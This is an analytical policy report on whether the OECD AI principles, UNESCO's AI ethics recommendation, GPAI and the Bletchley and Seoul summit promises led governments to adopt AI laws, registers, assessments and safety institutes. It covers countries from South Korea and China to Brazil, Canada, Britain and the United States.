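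South Korea may be the best case for the OECD's influence. It told the OECD that it had incorporated the principles into its national strategy, its ethical standards and its plan for trustworthy AI. It issued ethics guidelines in 2020, added a checklist for applying them in 2022, and then moved to binding law. But South Korean lawmakers could also watch the EU write its AI Act during the same years, and their category of high-impact AI closely resembles the EU's high-risk category. Nobody can say with much confidence what the law would have looked like without the OECD.

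Japan's parliament passed an AI law in May 2025. The law sets up a strategy headquarters under the prime minister and asks companies to cooperate with government policy. Officials can investigate harmful uses and issue guidance, but the law contains no fines. The law mostly promotes AI. On the ladder, it creates an institution but gives a rejected loan applicant no new rights. Rotenberg (2026), in *Internationalization vs. Sovereignty in AI Governance*, overstates what the law contains by describing it as a risk-based framework with human oversight.

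Japanese officials often cite the OECD principles, including in work on the country's AI guidelines for business. Japan also influenced those principles. It proposed international principles for AI development to the G7 in 2016 and adopted its own "human-centric" principles in March 2019, two months before the OECD acted. The OECD lists Japan's principles as aligned with its own, but that alignment partly reflects Japan's influence.

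### China and India

China endorsed the principles only through the G20, yet it has more binding AI rules than most OECD members. Since 2022 its internet regulator has required companies to register influential recommendation algorithms and let users switch off personalised recommendations. Rules for public generative AI services followed in 2023. Regulators completed rules on labelling AI-generated content in March 2025, and these took effect that September. China's 2021 data protection law also lets people demand an explanation of automated decisions that significantly affect them, and refuse decisions made only by a machine.

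On paper, China's rules meet parts of the OECD's transparency principle better than Japan's law does. They do not cite the OECD, though, and their purposes partly differ. Providers of generative AI must also keep their systems from producing content the state forbids, and Rotenberg sums up China's recent regulation as state control and content moderation with limited algorithmic transparency. China regulated online content heavily long before 2019 and would almost certainly have made these rules without the G20. Its citizens also have few independent courts or watchdogs to help them use the rights it has granted.

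In November 2025, India's technology ministry published AI governance guidelines based on seven broad principles, including fairness, accountability and systems that people can understand. It took these principles from a committee of the country's central bank. The ministry concluded that India did not yet need a separate AI law because existing laws could deal with most risks.

Some of those laws are recent, including India's Digital Personal Data Protection Act of 2023 and the rules that followed in 2025. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja and Chaithra, 2026) gives them much attention. The act does not give people a general right to an explanation of automated decisions, but in February 2026 the government legally required online platforms to label AI-generated content. The immediate worry was deepfakes, which would have pushed India to act regardless of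 what it had endorsed in 2019.

### Bills in Brazil and Canada

In May 2019, Brazil adhered to the OECD Recommendation, which gives "capacity for human determination" as an example of the safeguards AI needs. A data protection law Brazil had passed the year before would let people request a review of automated decisions about them, including decisions on credit. Less than two months after Brazil adhered, President Jair Bolsonaro vetoed a clause that would have required human reviewers in some cases. The veto was minor, but it is one of the few times a government had an immediate chance to apply a principle and did the opposite.

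A far more ambitious bill reached Brazil's Senate in 2023. According to the OECD, it would sort AI systems by risk, create a supervisory authority and set rules on civil liability. The Senate passed it in December 2024 and sent it to the Chamber of Deputies. In May 2026 Rotenberg named five countries with major new AI laws from the previous year, and Brazil was not among them. According to the OECD's 2026 survey, Brazil relies mainly on soft rules for AI within government, although it has funded AI projects and set up training for civil servants at five levels of responsibility.

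Canada tried to pass an AI law but failed. In June 2022 the government introduced the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act, which would have required companies to reduce the risks of "high-impact" systems and document how they did so. In an accompanying paper, the government said the bill aligned with the OECD principles. Critics objected that the bill left too much for ministers to settle later, including which systems would count as high-impact. The bill was still in committee when the parliamentary session ended in January 2025, and it lapsed along with the privacy bill the government had attached it to.

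The OECD and CAIDP both treated the failed bill as evidence of implementation. The OECD's 2024 report labelled it a proposal but used it as an example under four of the ten principles: human rights, transparency, accountability and the policy environment. Two years later, Rotenberg still gave the bill as one reason for Canada's place in CAIDP's top tier, in the same presentation that recorded its failure to pass. Organisations that count bills as progress should be prepared to subtract those that fail, but neither the OECD nor CAIDP seems to have a method for doing so.

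Canada's binding rules cover its own government. The 2019 directive on automated decisions requires federal agencies to assess a system's likely effects and publish the results before using it. This is a stronger measure than most adherents have taken, but the government wrote it before the OECD adopted its principles, and it does not apply to private companies such as banks.

### Britain and the United States

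In 2023 the British government published AI principles based on the OECD's and asked existing regulators to apply them in their own fields. The principles are not binding. A British loan applicant's rights against automated decisions come from data protection law, which Britain inherited from the EU.

Britain has one mandatory scheme that applies the transparency principle to the state. Central government bodies must publish records of certain algorithms they use in making decisions. The OECD found 131 records in the British register, compared with more than 1,300 algorithms in the Dutch one. The two registers differ in scope, so the comparison is rough, but 131 seems low for the departments and agencies of a large country.

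The US Congress has never passed a general AI statute. Most federal policy has come from the president, which makes it easy to reverse. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 told agencies to set standards for AI safety and to protect workers and civil rights, and the OECD cited it in 2024 as evidence of progress on regulation and jobs. President Trump revoked it in January 2025. Stanford HAI describes the order that followed as rescinding earlier AI directives in favour of American dominance and fewer regulatory barriers. His administration issued an action plan in July, along with orders on data centres, exports and government procurement. In December he issued another order to try to curb state AI laws.

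The United States never withdrew from the OECD Recommendation. Rotenberg argues that Trump's second administration has "effectively abandoned" the principles that the first accepted in 2019. That is right about much of the values-based section but overstates the case for the Recommendation as a whole. In November 2025 the government launched the Genesis Mission, a programme to speed up scientific research with AI, which fits the recommendation on research. New rules for federal agencies in April 2025 also kept the requirement to test high-impact AI and assess its effects before use. An American official could plausibly claim to be carrying out most of the OECD's recommendations to governments while repealing protections that the values-based principles call for.

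US states have meanwhile passed their own AI laws, and in July 2025 the Senate rejected a proposal to block such laws for ten years. California, Texas and Utah all passed laws that year in response to local concerns, such as chatbots that give mental health advice.

The table summarises what each government had in force by late 2026. The last column is a judgement based on dates and motives, so it is less certain than the others.

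| Government | In force | Link to the OECD principles | Likely without them? |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | AI Act in part, with high-risk rules still to come | Copies the definition of an AI system | Very probably |
| South Korea | AI Basic Act, with fines on hold | Strategy and ethical standards draw on them | Unclear |
| Japan | Promotion law without fines | Officials cite them, and Japan helped to shape them | Probably |
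| China | Binding rules on algorithms, generative AI and labels | None in the rules | Almost certainly |
| India | Guidelines, and a binding duty to label AI content | Similar themes from a domestic committee | Probably |
| Brazil | Right to a review under data protection law | The law came first | Yes |
| United Kingdom | Non-binding principles for regulators, and records of government algorithms | Principles based on them | Some form of policy, probably |
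| United States | Federal orders and agency rules, and state laws | A voluntary federal risk framework builds on them | Mostly |
| Canada | Directive for federal agencies | The directive came first | Yes |

The OECD text has clearly influenced definitions, strategies and guidelines, but its effect on statutes is much harder to find. South Korea is the only one of the nine where it may well have helped produce a binding law, and even there EU influence is a rival explanation.

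### The principles that travelled

Governments have followed the OECD's advice on strategies, research and skills far more consistently than its advice on transparency, accountability and redress. The OECD's 2026 survey shows this pattern within government itself.

| Measure for AI used in government | Countries, out of 36 |
|---|---|
| Strategy | 33 |
| Funding | 32 |
| Training for officials | 32 |
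| An institution responsible for governing it | 30 |
| Compulsory risk assessment before use | 14 |
| Audits after a system is in use | 11 |
| Law or standard on algorithmic transparency | 11 |
| Way for citizens to give feedback or complain | 8 |
| Open register of algorithms | 6 |

Far fewer governments have adopted measures that give someone the power to inspect a system, stop it or complain about it. Oversight bodies are common, but most write guidance, and fewer carry out audits or enforce rules. Only seven countries have an accountability framework for misuse or errors involving generative AI.

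These figures are especially informative because they concern the state's own systems. A government that fails to make banks explain their decisions may be yielding to the banks, but a ministry doesn't need any company's agreement to publish a list of its own algorithms. Even so, 30 of the 36 countries had no open register. Software suppliers might object to disclosure, but officials may also prefer not to expose their decisions to challenge.

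The share of countries with a transparency standard or an open register rose from 21% in 2023 to 31% in 2025. The survey misses recent changes because it covers the period to the end of 2024, when most of the AI Act did not yet apply. Several EU governments said they were preparing new controls to comply with the Act. If enforceable controls become common in Europe over the next few years, it will be mostly because of the Act, which is legally binding, rather than the principles.

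When the OECD sent a questionnaire to adherents to its AI principles in December 2023, some governments answered that their main challenge was turning the values-based principles into practical measures, because the principles are so general. Several also wanted more detailed guidance. The OECD has since published a toolkit of policy options and examples to help governments apply the principles, according to Digital Watch's *OECD launches AI Policy Toolkit for governments*.

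The principles are vague, but that can't be the whole explanation. "Fostering a digital ecosystem" is at least as vague as "accountability", yet governments reported 400 initiatives under it. Legislators have also written precise rules about explanations when they wanted to, as Norway's did for public bodies and America's did for lenders.

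## What followed from UNESCO's recommendation and from membership of GPAI?

The OECD principles may have changed few laws because they are short and general. UNESCO's recommendation, which nearly every country accepted, is much more detailed and sets out actions for governments in 11 policy areas. If detailed instructions make governments act, it should have led to more action than the OECD principles did. The Global Partnership on AI (GPAI), by contrast, began as a small group, mostly of rich democracies, and asked them to do almost nothing in domestic policy. It should have led to more action if like-minded governments achieve more in a small group.

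### UNESCO's most demanding clauses

The strictest parts of the UNESCO text concern governments' own use of AI. Governments should set up a procedure for ethical impact assessments, in which a public body works out whom an AI system might harm and how to prevent that harm. Outsiders should review the system, and the results should be public "where appropriate". Public bodies should also examine the systems they already use and prohibit any that would violate the state's human rights obligations.

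Some of the other clauses are nearly as specific. Under them, people whose rights are at stake in an AI-assisted decision should be able to get the reasons for it and make their case to a designated employee who can correct it, which would help the rejected loan applicant. Governments should set aside public money for schemes that promote gender equality, and users should be able to refuse to deal with an AI system and ask for a human.

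The bluntest clause in UNESCO's recommendation reads, "AI systems should not be used for social scoring or mass surveillance purposes." It has no exceptions, but the recommendation defines neither term.

On the ladder of evidence, these clauses call for budgets, statutes and enforcement. Most of UNESCO's members would have to change a good deal to comply, so the text has depth on paper. Surprisingly, nobody objected to it. The words "on a voluntary basis" must have helped, and many governments may not have paid much attention. According to UNESCO's *Final Report by the Rapporteur of the Intergovernmental Meeting of Experts* (2021), 102 of the 193 members took part in the meeting that negotiated the draft in April and June that year.

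Even rich members have been slow to require assessments. Fewer than half of the governments in the OECD's 2026 survey made their own agencies assess risks before using AI.

### The Readiness Assessment Methodology

UNESCO has no inspectors. In the recommendation, it offered "interested" members a method to assess how prepared they were, which it launched in December 2022 as the Readiness Assessment Methodology. In a brochure, UNESCO says the method sets its recommendation apart from other international texts and will help "ensure real change on the ground".

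An assessment usually goes like this:

1. A government agrees to take part and chooses a ministry or agency to work with UNESCO. In El Salvador this was the national AI agency, according to Digital Watch's *UNESCO assessment supports ethical AI roadmap in El Salvador*.
2. UNESCO or a partner brings in researchers, often from a consultancy. PMCG's *AI Readiness Assessment in Ukraine* describes one such firm's work.
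3. The researchers collect facts about the country's laws, economy and technology.
4. They consult officials, companies, academics and civil society groups.
5. They write a report with recommendations, which UNESCO and the government launch together.

The researchers examine five dimensions. UNESCO's questionnaire for national reports uses much the same headings, and its questions show roughly what each dimension covers.

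- **Legal:** whether the country has an AI strategy, a data protection law and rules on who is liable for harm.
- **Social and cultural:** the digital gender gap, public trust in AI, environmental policy, and whether there is enough data in the country's own languages.
- **Scientific and educational:** research spending, the number of AI researchers, and courses on AI and its ethics.
- **Economic:** AI companies, private investment and how widely firms use AI.
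- **Technical and infrastructural:** internet access, data centres and work on technical standards.

Much of this concerns how ready a country is to use AI rather than whether its police or welfare offices use it responsibly. A country could improve its score on connectivity and research while ignoring the clause on surveillance.

Governments can still learn from the assessments. UNESCO (2025) reported that in Senegal, farming and environmental tools trained only on data from French-speaking cities did not work well in the countryside or in local languages. Assessors in several countries also reported shortages of skills, research money and internet access.

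### Seventy assessments, mostly on donors' money

Governments have taken up the method quickly. *The Netherlands scores well on UNESCO recommendation for ethical use of AI* (2025), from the Dutch research organisation TNO, reported that over 60 countries were preparing an assessment in May 2025. UNESCO reported over 70 that November. Others have started since, including Kazakhstan, according to AI Spectrum India's *Kazakhstan launches UNESCO’s AI Readiness Assessment Methodology* (2026).

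These figures include assessments that had barely begun. UNESCO or its partners have launched reports on Chile, the Netherlands, Egypt and El Salvador. India's came out at a summit in New Delhi in February 2026, according to CADE's *UNESCO and India release AI readiness assessment at India AI Impact Summit* (2026), and the UNDP's *BANGLADESH Artificial Intelligence Readiness Assessment Report* (2025) is also public. The Hariri Foundation's catalogue, *AI Reports Observatory*, also lists reports on Ghana and Ukraine. UNESCO has drawn findings from its work in Senegal, South Africa, Kenya and Indonesia. The assessments have therefore produced reports or findings in at least 12 countries, and the true number is probably much higher.

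Most of the money comes from outside the countries being assessed. UNESCO lists 24 countries under Japanese funding, 18 under a European Commission project and 15 under projects funded by the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation, an American charity. If no country appears twice, donors have paid for assessments in 57 of the 70 or so countries, so the spread of the method reflects donors' budgets as well as governments' enthusiasm.

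Governments do seem to want this kind of help. The United Nations Development Programme (UNDP) offers a similar assessment. Its paper *Reading AI Readiness Backwards* (2026) draws on 26 assessments that UNDP completed between 2024 and 2026, with 10 more under way. But a government gives up very little by accepting a free assessment, particularly when it can ignore the advice.

It is much harder to say how many assessments led to a law or a budget. In a review of its work in 2024, UNESCO reported "assisting 60" members in putting the principles into national laws and policies. That is close to the number of countries with an assessment under way at the time, so it probably counts the countries UNESCO was helping rather than new laws. To find out what the help achieved, one has to look at individual countries.

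### Chile and Egypt after their assessments

Chile was the first country to publish its assessment. UNESCO worked on it for a year with the government and a consultancy, and intended it to inform an update of the national AI policy. The assessors found that ministries coordinated poorly on data and that Chile had no policy on AI and the environment. According to Indicelatam, a Chilean website, they recommended that Chile give priority to laws on data protection and cybersecurity, retrain workers, and create a specialised body to oversee AI policy.

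Chile then did much of this. In May 2024 the government published its updated policy and sent Congress a bill to regulate AI according to risk. That year Chile also enacted both laws the assessors wanted. The data protection law creates an agency that can impose fines, which would put Chile fairly high on the ladder.

UNESCO's part looks smaller given the dates. The Chilean government had sent Congress the data protection bill in 2017 and the cybersecurity bill in early 2022, before UNESCO launched its method, so the assessors were recommending that Chile finish what it had started. They may have helped to keep up the pressure, but both laws would probably have passed anyway. UNESCO is more likely to have influenced the AI bill, though that bill borrows heavily from the EU's approach and was still in Congress at the end of 2025. The clearest result is therefore the updated policy, which is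 on the lowest rung.

Egypt's EU-funded assessment is harder to trace. Middle East AI News' *Egypt, UNESCO launch 2025 AI readiness report* says that the assessment's recommendations went into the country's second AI strategy, for 2025 to 2030. But the assessment was not public when officials launched it, so outsiders could not check which recommendations the government had accepted.

The International Science Council (2026) reports that Egypt's national AI council established a personal data protection centre in 2025. UNESCO would want this step, since its recommendation calls for independent oversight of personal data. However, a 2020 Egyptian law had already provided for such a centre, a year before UNESCO adopted the recommendation. The assessment may have encouraged Egypt to carry out its overdue law, which would be useful, but nobody has shown that it did.

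It is even harder to treat the assessment report as a cause of policy in India, where the technology ministry published its AI guidelines three months before it launched the assessment. Officials may have seen drafts of the report by then.

### What governments report to UNESCO

The periodic reports are supposed to cover every member, including those that never ask for an assessment. For the first round, UNESCO asked governments to name a contact person by the end of September 2024 and then fill in an online questionnaire. Each government's answers would count as its official national report, but UNESCO would publish them only with that government's permission.

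Estonia reported that it had translated UNESCO's recommendation, passed it to several ministries and held a workshop for teachers, but had not used either of UNESCO's assessment tools. It said it would implement the recommendation largely through the EU's AI Act and its own existing AI plans. The register entry in the Estonian Ministry of Culture's *Reports from Member States on the Implementation of the 2021 UNESCO Recommendation* (2025) dates the report to 11 March 2025.

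Many of the questions call for a yes or no, and Estonia almost always answered yes, but some of those answers relied on general laws rather than measures specific to AI. It reported rules on buying AI systems, but explained that these were its general procurement rules. The liability regime it reported for harm from AI was the ordinary law of liability, and it had no plans for a separate one. It also answered yes on diversity in the AI workforce, based on general equality laws.

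Estonia was open about all this, and general laws can protect people well. But counting the yes answers across countries would greatly overstate how much governments had done because of the recommendation. Estonia also did not answer any question about social scoring or mass surveillance, the two practices the recommendation most plainly opposes. One legal adviser both completed the questionnaire and certified the result, after consulting public bodies, companies and universities.

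Reporting on another UNESCO recommendation gives a rough idea of how many governments might report on the AI one. The General Conference adopted a recommendation on open science at the same session in 2021, and 77 countries reported on it in the first round, according to Japan's National Diet Library. If governments reported on AI at the same rate, around three in five failed to meet their legal duty to report.

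Survey participation can improve. In a separate survey on public access to official information, UNESCO (2025) received responses from 43 members in 2019 and 125 in 2024. A government that expects the same questions every few years has a reason to keep records, and perhaps to have something better to report. Gaeimelwe Goitsemang, an inspector with the UN's Joint Inspection Unit, found in *Review of management and administration* (2026) that UNESCO lacks a central system for tracking decisions and that this weakens accountability. The finding concerns UNESCO's own governance, but it suggests that UNESCO is not well placed to follow up on the decisions of 194 governments.

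### China and the surveillance clause

China accepted the clause against social scoring and mass surveillance in 2021. Its social credit system, the example most people think of, is a poor test of whether it has complied, because China could plausibly argue that the clause does not apply. The system consists mainly of government records on companies and blacklists of people who, for instance, refuse to pay court debts. Some cities have run points schemes for residents, but there is no single national score for each citizen, and much of the system needs no AI.

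Surveillance in Xinjiang, the region where most of China's Uyghurs live, is much harder to reconcile with the recommendation. In 2019 Human Rights Watch reverse-engineered a police app and showed how it fed a system that combined data from checkpoints, phones and cameras. The system flagged people for investigation for reasons such as using too much electricity. In August 2022, nine months after UNESCO's members adopted the recommendation, the UN's human rights office described extensive surveillance in the region. The Chinese government defends its policies there as counter-terrorism.

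China built this system before 2021, and outsiders have little access to Xinjiang, so it is difficult to know how police practice has changed since. China's later rules do not suggest that its approach has changed. Facial recognition regulations that took effect in June 2025 limit how companies can use people's faces, but they allow cameras in public places where necessary for public security, and the state decides what public security requires.

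A clearer definition of mass surveillance would cause trouble for other members too. Computer Weekly listed both Britain and China among the countries that adopted the text. British police have since greatly expanded their use of cameras that check the faces of passers-by against a watchlist. Civil liberties groups call this mass surveillance. The police reply that they are looking for particular people and delete everyone else's data almost immediately. The British and Chinese governments can both say they comply, because UNESCO's members never agreed on what "mass surveillance" means.

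### American membership of UNESCO

The United States gave notice in October 2017 that it would leave UNESCO, and it left on 31 December 2018. It sent observers to the 2021 negotiations but had no vote. UNESCO's members voted to readmit it in June 2023, and it rejoined in July. Biden administration officials had argued that staying away let China shape international standards on AI.

On 22 July 2025 the Trump administration announced that the United States would leave UNESCO again on 31 December 2026. The State Department objected to UNESCO's admission of Palestine as a member and to what it considered a divisive, globalist agenda. The AI recommendation was not among its main complaints.

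The United States did not have to endorse the recommendation separately when it rejoined UNESCO. For about three and a half years it has had the same reporting duties as other members. Its AI policy changed sharply during that time, but both that policy and its UNESCO membership changed with the presidency. There is no sign that rejoining UNESCO made American policy stricter or that the decision to leave made it looser.

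Losing the United States costs UNESCO about 8% of its budget, though it has other sources of money. Qalampir.uz, an Uzbek news site, quotes Audrey Azoulay, then UNESCO's Director-General, as saying in October 2025 that its resources had risen by 82% in eight years, mainly because voluntary contributions had tripled. Voluntary contributions also fund the readiness assessments, which can probably continue without the United States as long as Japan, the EU and private foundations stay interested.

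### GPAI's research and its merger with the OECD

GPAI grew out of a much more ambitious plan, announced by Canada and France in December 2018, for an international panel on AI modelled on the scientific panel that advises governments on climate change. American officials objected that it would be too bureaucratic and could slow AI development. They changed their minds in May 2020, when the White House presented GPAI as a way for democracies to counter China's use of AI.

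By the launch that June, members had settled on the modest aim of bridging the gap between theory and practice through research and pilot projects. GPAI would not write standards or principles, since it already had the OECD's. Its experts, mostly volunteers, joined working groups on responsible AI, data governance, the future of work, and innovation and commercialisation. Centres in Montreal and Paris supported them, and the OECD provided the secretariat.

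GPAI's membership doubled in its first two and a half years, from 14 countries to 28, plus the European Union. Senegal, which joined in 2022, was the first African member. In July 2024, GPAI merged with the OECD's AI work, which made every OECD country a member and brought the total to 44. Sixteen countries entered this way without having to apply, so the growth after 2022 is weak evidence of how attractive GPAI was. Only Malta and Saudi Arabia have joined since the merger.

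The working groups regularly published reports. They advised governments on using AI against climate change, studied how to share data through trusts, and proposed ways to test whether social media algorithms push users towards harmful content. The reports were often competent and occasionally original, but governments had never agreed to follow the experts' advice, so they broke no promise by ignoring it.

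An EU rule is the best candidate for a change in a member's domestic policy that resulted from GPAI's influence. In 2023, experts from GPAI's social media project proposed requiring companies to provide a reliable way to detect a powerful generative model's output before releasing the model to the public. The AI Act, which the EU adopted the following year, requires providers to mark AI-generated content in a machine-readable form. The two ideas are similar, and the EU is a founding member of GPAI. But many others were calling for watermarks by then, and large AI companies promised the White House in July 2023 that they would develop them. GPAI's experts may have influenced the wording or strengthened the case, but the EU would probably have adopted a similar rule without them.

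Money limited what GPAI could do. Canada and Quebec promised up to C$15 million over five years for the Montreal centre, and France supported the Paris centre, so the two countries that had proposed the partnership paid much of its cost. If all 46 member countries paid the €20,000 annual fee charged to new members, they would raise €920,000 a year, enough for a small office but not for a research programme on the scale of the climate panel's.

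The case for GPAI is that it was cheap and gave officials regular access to independent experts, which smaller governments in particular may lack. It shouldn't be blamed for failing to change laws, because its members never gave it that job. The case against it is that the OECD already had a network of AI experts, and many of the same governments were paying for both. Governments largely conceded this point by agreeing to the merger, which ended the duplication but also GPAI's existence as a separate small club.

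### What universality and club membership achieved

UNESCO reached countries that the OECD and GPAI did not. Bangladesh, Kenya and El Salvador belong to neither, and each now has an outside assessment of its AI laws and institutions. In October 2025 Euronews (2025) quoted Matthieu Guével, UNESCO's communications director, as saying that agreement among 194 members on a norm "is not symbolic". He was talking about other subjects, including the ethics of neurotechnology, but the same defence applies to AI. Campaigners in any member country can now quote their government's own position on surveillance back to it, which is useful, though less so where campaigning is dangerous.

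GPAI had leverage that UNESCO lacks, because it could turn applicants away. It used this mainly to get them to accept the OECD Recommendation, as Saudi Arabia did before joining, so its most visible effect on governments was to get them to sign up to another set of principles. Once a country had joined, its standing in GPAI depended little on what it did at home. The 16 countries that entered through the merger did not even have to argue for their admission.

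No law can yet be traced with confidence to UNESCO's recommendation, despite its detailed instructions, or to GPAI, despite its small membership. UNESCO's vaguest clauses are easier to excuse, because 193 governments were unlikely to agree to a precise ban on mass surveillance. GPAI needed agreement only from its founders, fourteen like-minded countries and the EU. They could have defined social scoring and promised not to do it, but they chose to commission research instead.

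## What became of the promises made at Bletchley and Seoul?

The governments that met at Bletchley Park in November 2023 and in Seoul six months later were more specific than GPAI's founders, who never told one another what to build or ban at home. They promised a scientific report, testing institutes and tests of new models. Anyone can check whether these exist, and most do. Governments have done much less about the promise most likely to constrain them, which was to work out how dangerous an AI model must be before somebody has to act.

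The promises are spread across several texts. In *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), governments resolved to support an international research network on frontier AI safety and put public testing capacity on their agenda. New Zealand joined them in October 2024. The detailed promises about testing are in a separate statement by the summit's British chair, *Safety Testing* (2023), which covers only ten countries, the EU and ten companies. The ten countries did not include China, India or Brazil. The Seoul texts added a network of institutes, joint testing guidelines and work on thresholds.

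The table shows how each promise had fared by late 2026, and which of the eight governments compared earlier had a part in it.

| Promise | Summit | Result | Governments involved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared scientific report on AI risk | Bletchley, Seoul | First edition in January 2025, second in February 2026 | All eight for the first edition; the United States did not back the second |
| National AI safety institutes | Bletchley, Seoul | At least five, plus looser equivalents | Britain, the United States, Japan, South Korea and Canada; the EU, India and China in other forms |
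| Network between institutes | Seoul | Ten members since November 2024 | Britain, the United States, Japan, South Korea, Canada and the EU |
| Tests before and after release | Bletchley | Regular, but mostly voluntary | Mainly Britain and the United States |
| Joint testing guidelines | Seoul | First document in July 2026 | The six in the network |
| Proposals on thresholds for severe risk | Seoul | No joint proposal | None |

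### The scientific report

At Bletchley, governments backed a report on what researchers know about the risks of advanced AI, chaired by the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. An interim version came out just before the Seoul summit, where ministers said they looked forward to the full report before the next summit, in Paris. The full report appeared on 29 January 2025, less than two weeks before the Paris summit. Thirty countries, including China and the United States, had named members of its advisory panel. A second edition followed in February 2026. *2026 February "AI Evaluation" Digest* (2026), a specialist newsletter, calls the report "an authoritative source".

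Governments kept this promise on time. The Seoul ministers had also resolved to work together on later reports, but Bengio confirmed that the United States had not backed the second edition.

The report was also one of the easiest promises to keep, because it summarises research and, by design, recommends no policies. A government can therefore endorse it without accepting any particular rule.

### Setting up the institutes

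Britain had created a £100 million taskforce on frontier AI earlier in 2023, and at Bletchley it turned the taskforce into the AI Safety Institute. The United States announced its own institute the same week, inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department. Japan followed in February 2024, and Canada and South Korea that November.

Other governments chose looser arrangements. The EU relies on its AI Office, which also helps to enforce the AI Act. In January 2025, India announced an institute that would be spread across universities and research centres. China's nearest equivalent, formed in February 2025, is an association of existing research bodies. Brazil signed neither of the Seoul texts and is not in the network.

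The summits probably deserve some credit for this. Alarm about ChatGPT would have led many governments to act on AI safety anyway, but it doesn't explain why several of them set up the same kind of body, with much the same name, in little more than a year. Canada and South Korea launched theirs within about a week of the network's first meeting in November 2024. Australia attended that meeting without an institute and announced one a year later. This is better evidence that an international text changed what governments did than anything that followed the OECD principles, although it concerns new offices rather than new laws.

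The institutes' budgets vary widely. The American institute gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of what its British counterpart receives, according to *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report published by ABC News. That puts the British budget at around $80 million. Canada promised C$50 million over five years, or about US$7 million a year. The United States has most of the leading AI companies, yet it spends only about $3 million a year more than Canada promised. None of this breaks the Bletchley promise, under which governments planned to invest in testing "depending on their circumstances".

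Britain has since announced more money. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) mentions another £500 million in the latest Budget, but that has to pay for cyber defences and protection for schools, hospitals and councils as well as frontier AI testing. It is unclear how much of it the institute will get.

### New names and narrower mandates

On 14 February 2025, three days after the Paris summit, Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, said it would focus on serious risks such as weapons, cyber-attacks and crime, and would not work on bias or freedom of speech. Governments at Bletchley had also wanted tests for "societal harms", so the new mandate was narrower than the promise. But the institute had always put most of its effort into the more extreme risks, and it continued to study whether people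 could lose control of AI systems.

The American change was sharper. In June 2025 the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, renamed the US institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and complained that others had used national security as an excuse for censorship and regulation. He made the centre the AI industry's main contact in government. He told it to examine foreign AI systems and guard against foreign rules that would burden American companies.

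The centre has since changed its name again, to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), because President Trump prefers to call AI "super intelligence". Its work has changed less than its three names suggest.

### Testing before release

Governments agreed at Bletchley that frontier models should be tested before and after release. They also accepted a growing role in ensuring this for models "developed within their countries". Most leading developers outside China are American, so the promise depended heavily on what the United States did.

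Britain set its institute a more immediate goal, to be ready to assess models due for release in 2024. The institute met that goal, and by the end of the year it and its American counterpart had jointly tested an Anthropic model and an OpenAI model before release and published the results.

American testing of AI models continued after the change of president and then expanded. The first American agreements, with Anthropic and OpenAI, date from August 2024, under Joe Biden, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI*. The Trump administration renegotiated both and, in May 2026, signed new ones with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* reports that CAISI had by then completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models.

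The tests can be quite thorough. Companies often hand over versions of a model with weaker safeguards or none, because testers can learn little about what information a model could provide on nerve agents if it refuses to discuss them. Staff from across government can take part, and some tests can take place in classified settings.

The American centre stopped publishing its research in 2026, and in August members of Congress began asking why. The governments at Bletchley had planned to share results, when they could do so safely, with other countries where a model would be available. Officials may still be doing that in private, but the public can no longer check whether they are.

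The American centre has also had trouble keeping a leader. The government hired a director in April 2026 and dismissed him within days. His replacement resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST is now also acting director. Two former officials told the Associated Press that the government had informally asked staff to report to a White House office. Critics worry that the White House could soften or bury findings that embarrass the industry, while others think the link could bring the centre more attention and money. Both seem possible, but the centre can't easily show that nobody has interfered with its work if it publishes nothing.

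The rules for American testing are just as hard to see. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported that the White House finished a voluntary framework for testing frontier models in August 2026 and had still not released it in September. Earlier, in May, Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) noted reports that the administration was considering some form of government clearance for new models. Adopting that idea would have made testing a condition of release instead of voluntary for the companies.

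British testers depend on the companies' goodwill too. In November 2026, the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* praised AISI's work but pointed out that the institute is not a regulator. No law guarantees AISI access to a model before release, requires developers to tell it about incidents, or settles what happens when it considers a model less safe than the developer does.

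In *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* (2026), AI minister Kanishka Narayan compared the present to 1833, when Britain created its first factory inspectorate. He said that earlier laws protecting child workers had achieved little because the state could not enforce them. The comparison is a good one, but Parliament let the four original inspectors enter factories without the owners' consent, and AISI has no such right, though it has over a hundred technical experts.

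The EU is the main exception among the eight governments. Since August 2026, the European Commission has had the legal power under the AI Act to demand access to general-purpose models and evaluate them. China regulates its own AI companies heavily, but it did not join the Bletchley testing statement and is not in the network. The most capable Chinese models are therefore outside the arrangement, except when another country's institute tests them after release.

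### The network

The institutes' network held its first meeting in San Francisco in November 2024. Its ten members are Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, Britain and the United States. Germany and Italy had supported the idea in Seoul but are represented only through the EU. Kenya is a member although it was not among the governments that agreed to the Seoul Declaration.

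In the network's first year, its members ran joint testing exercises, including one in ten languages, among them Kiswahili and Telugu. The multilingual exercise was a reasonable response to the ministers at Seoul, who had asked for testing methods that accounted for linguistic and cultural differences.

In December 2025, the members of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes met in San Diego, and the network was renamed the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. A British press release, *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* (2025), presents the change as a renewed focus on long-term priorities and announces Britain as the network's coordinator. The British and American institutes had already dropped "safety" from their names.

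The network's new name is at least accurate. AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* describes the network's work as strengthening the science of AI testing. The American centre participates partly to "advocate for U.S. interests" (NIST, 2026). A technical programme may be the only kind that the members can still agree on, and it probably helped keep the United States in the network after 2025.

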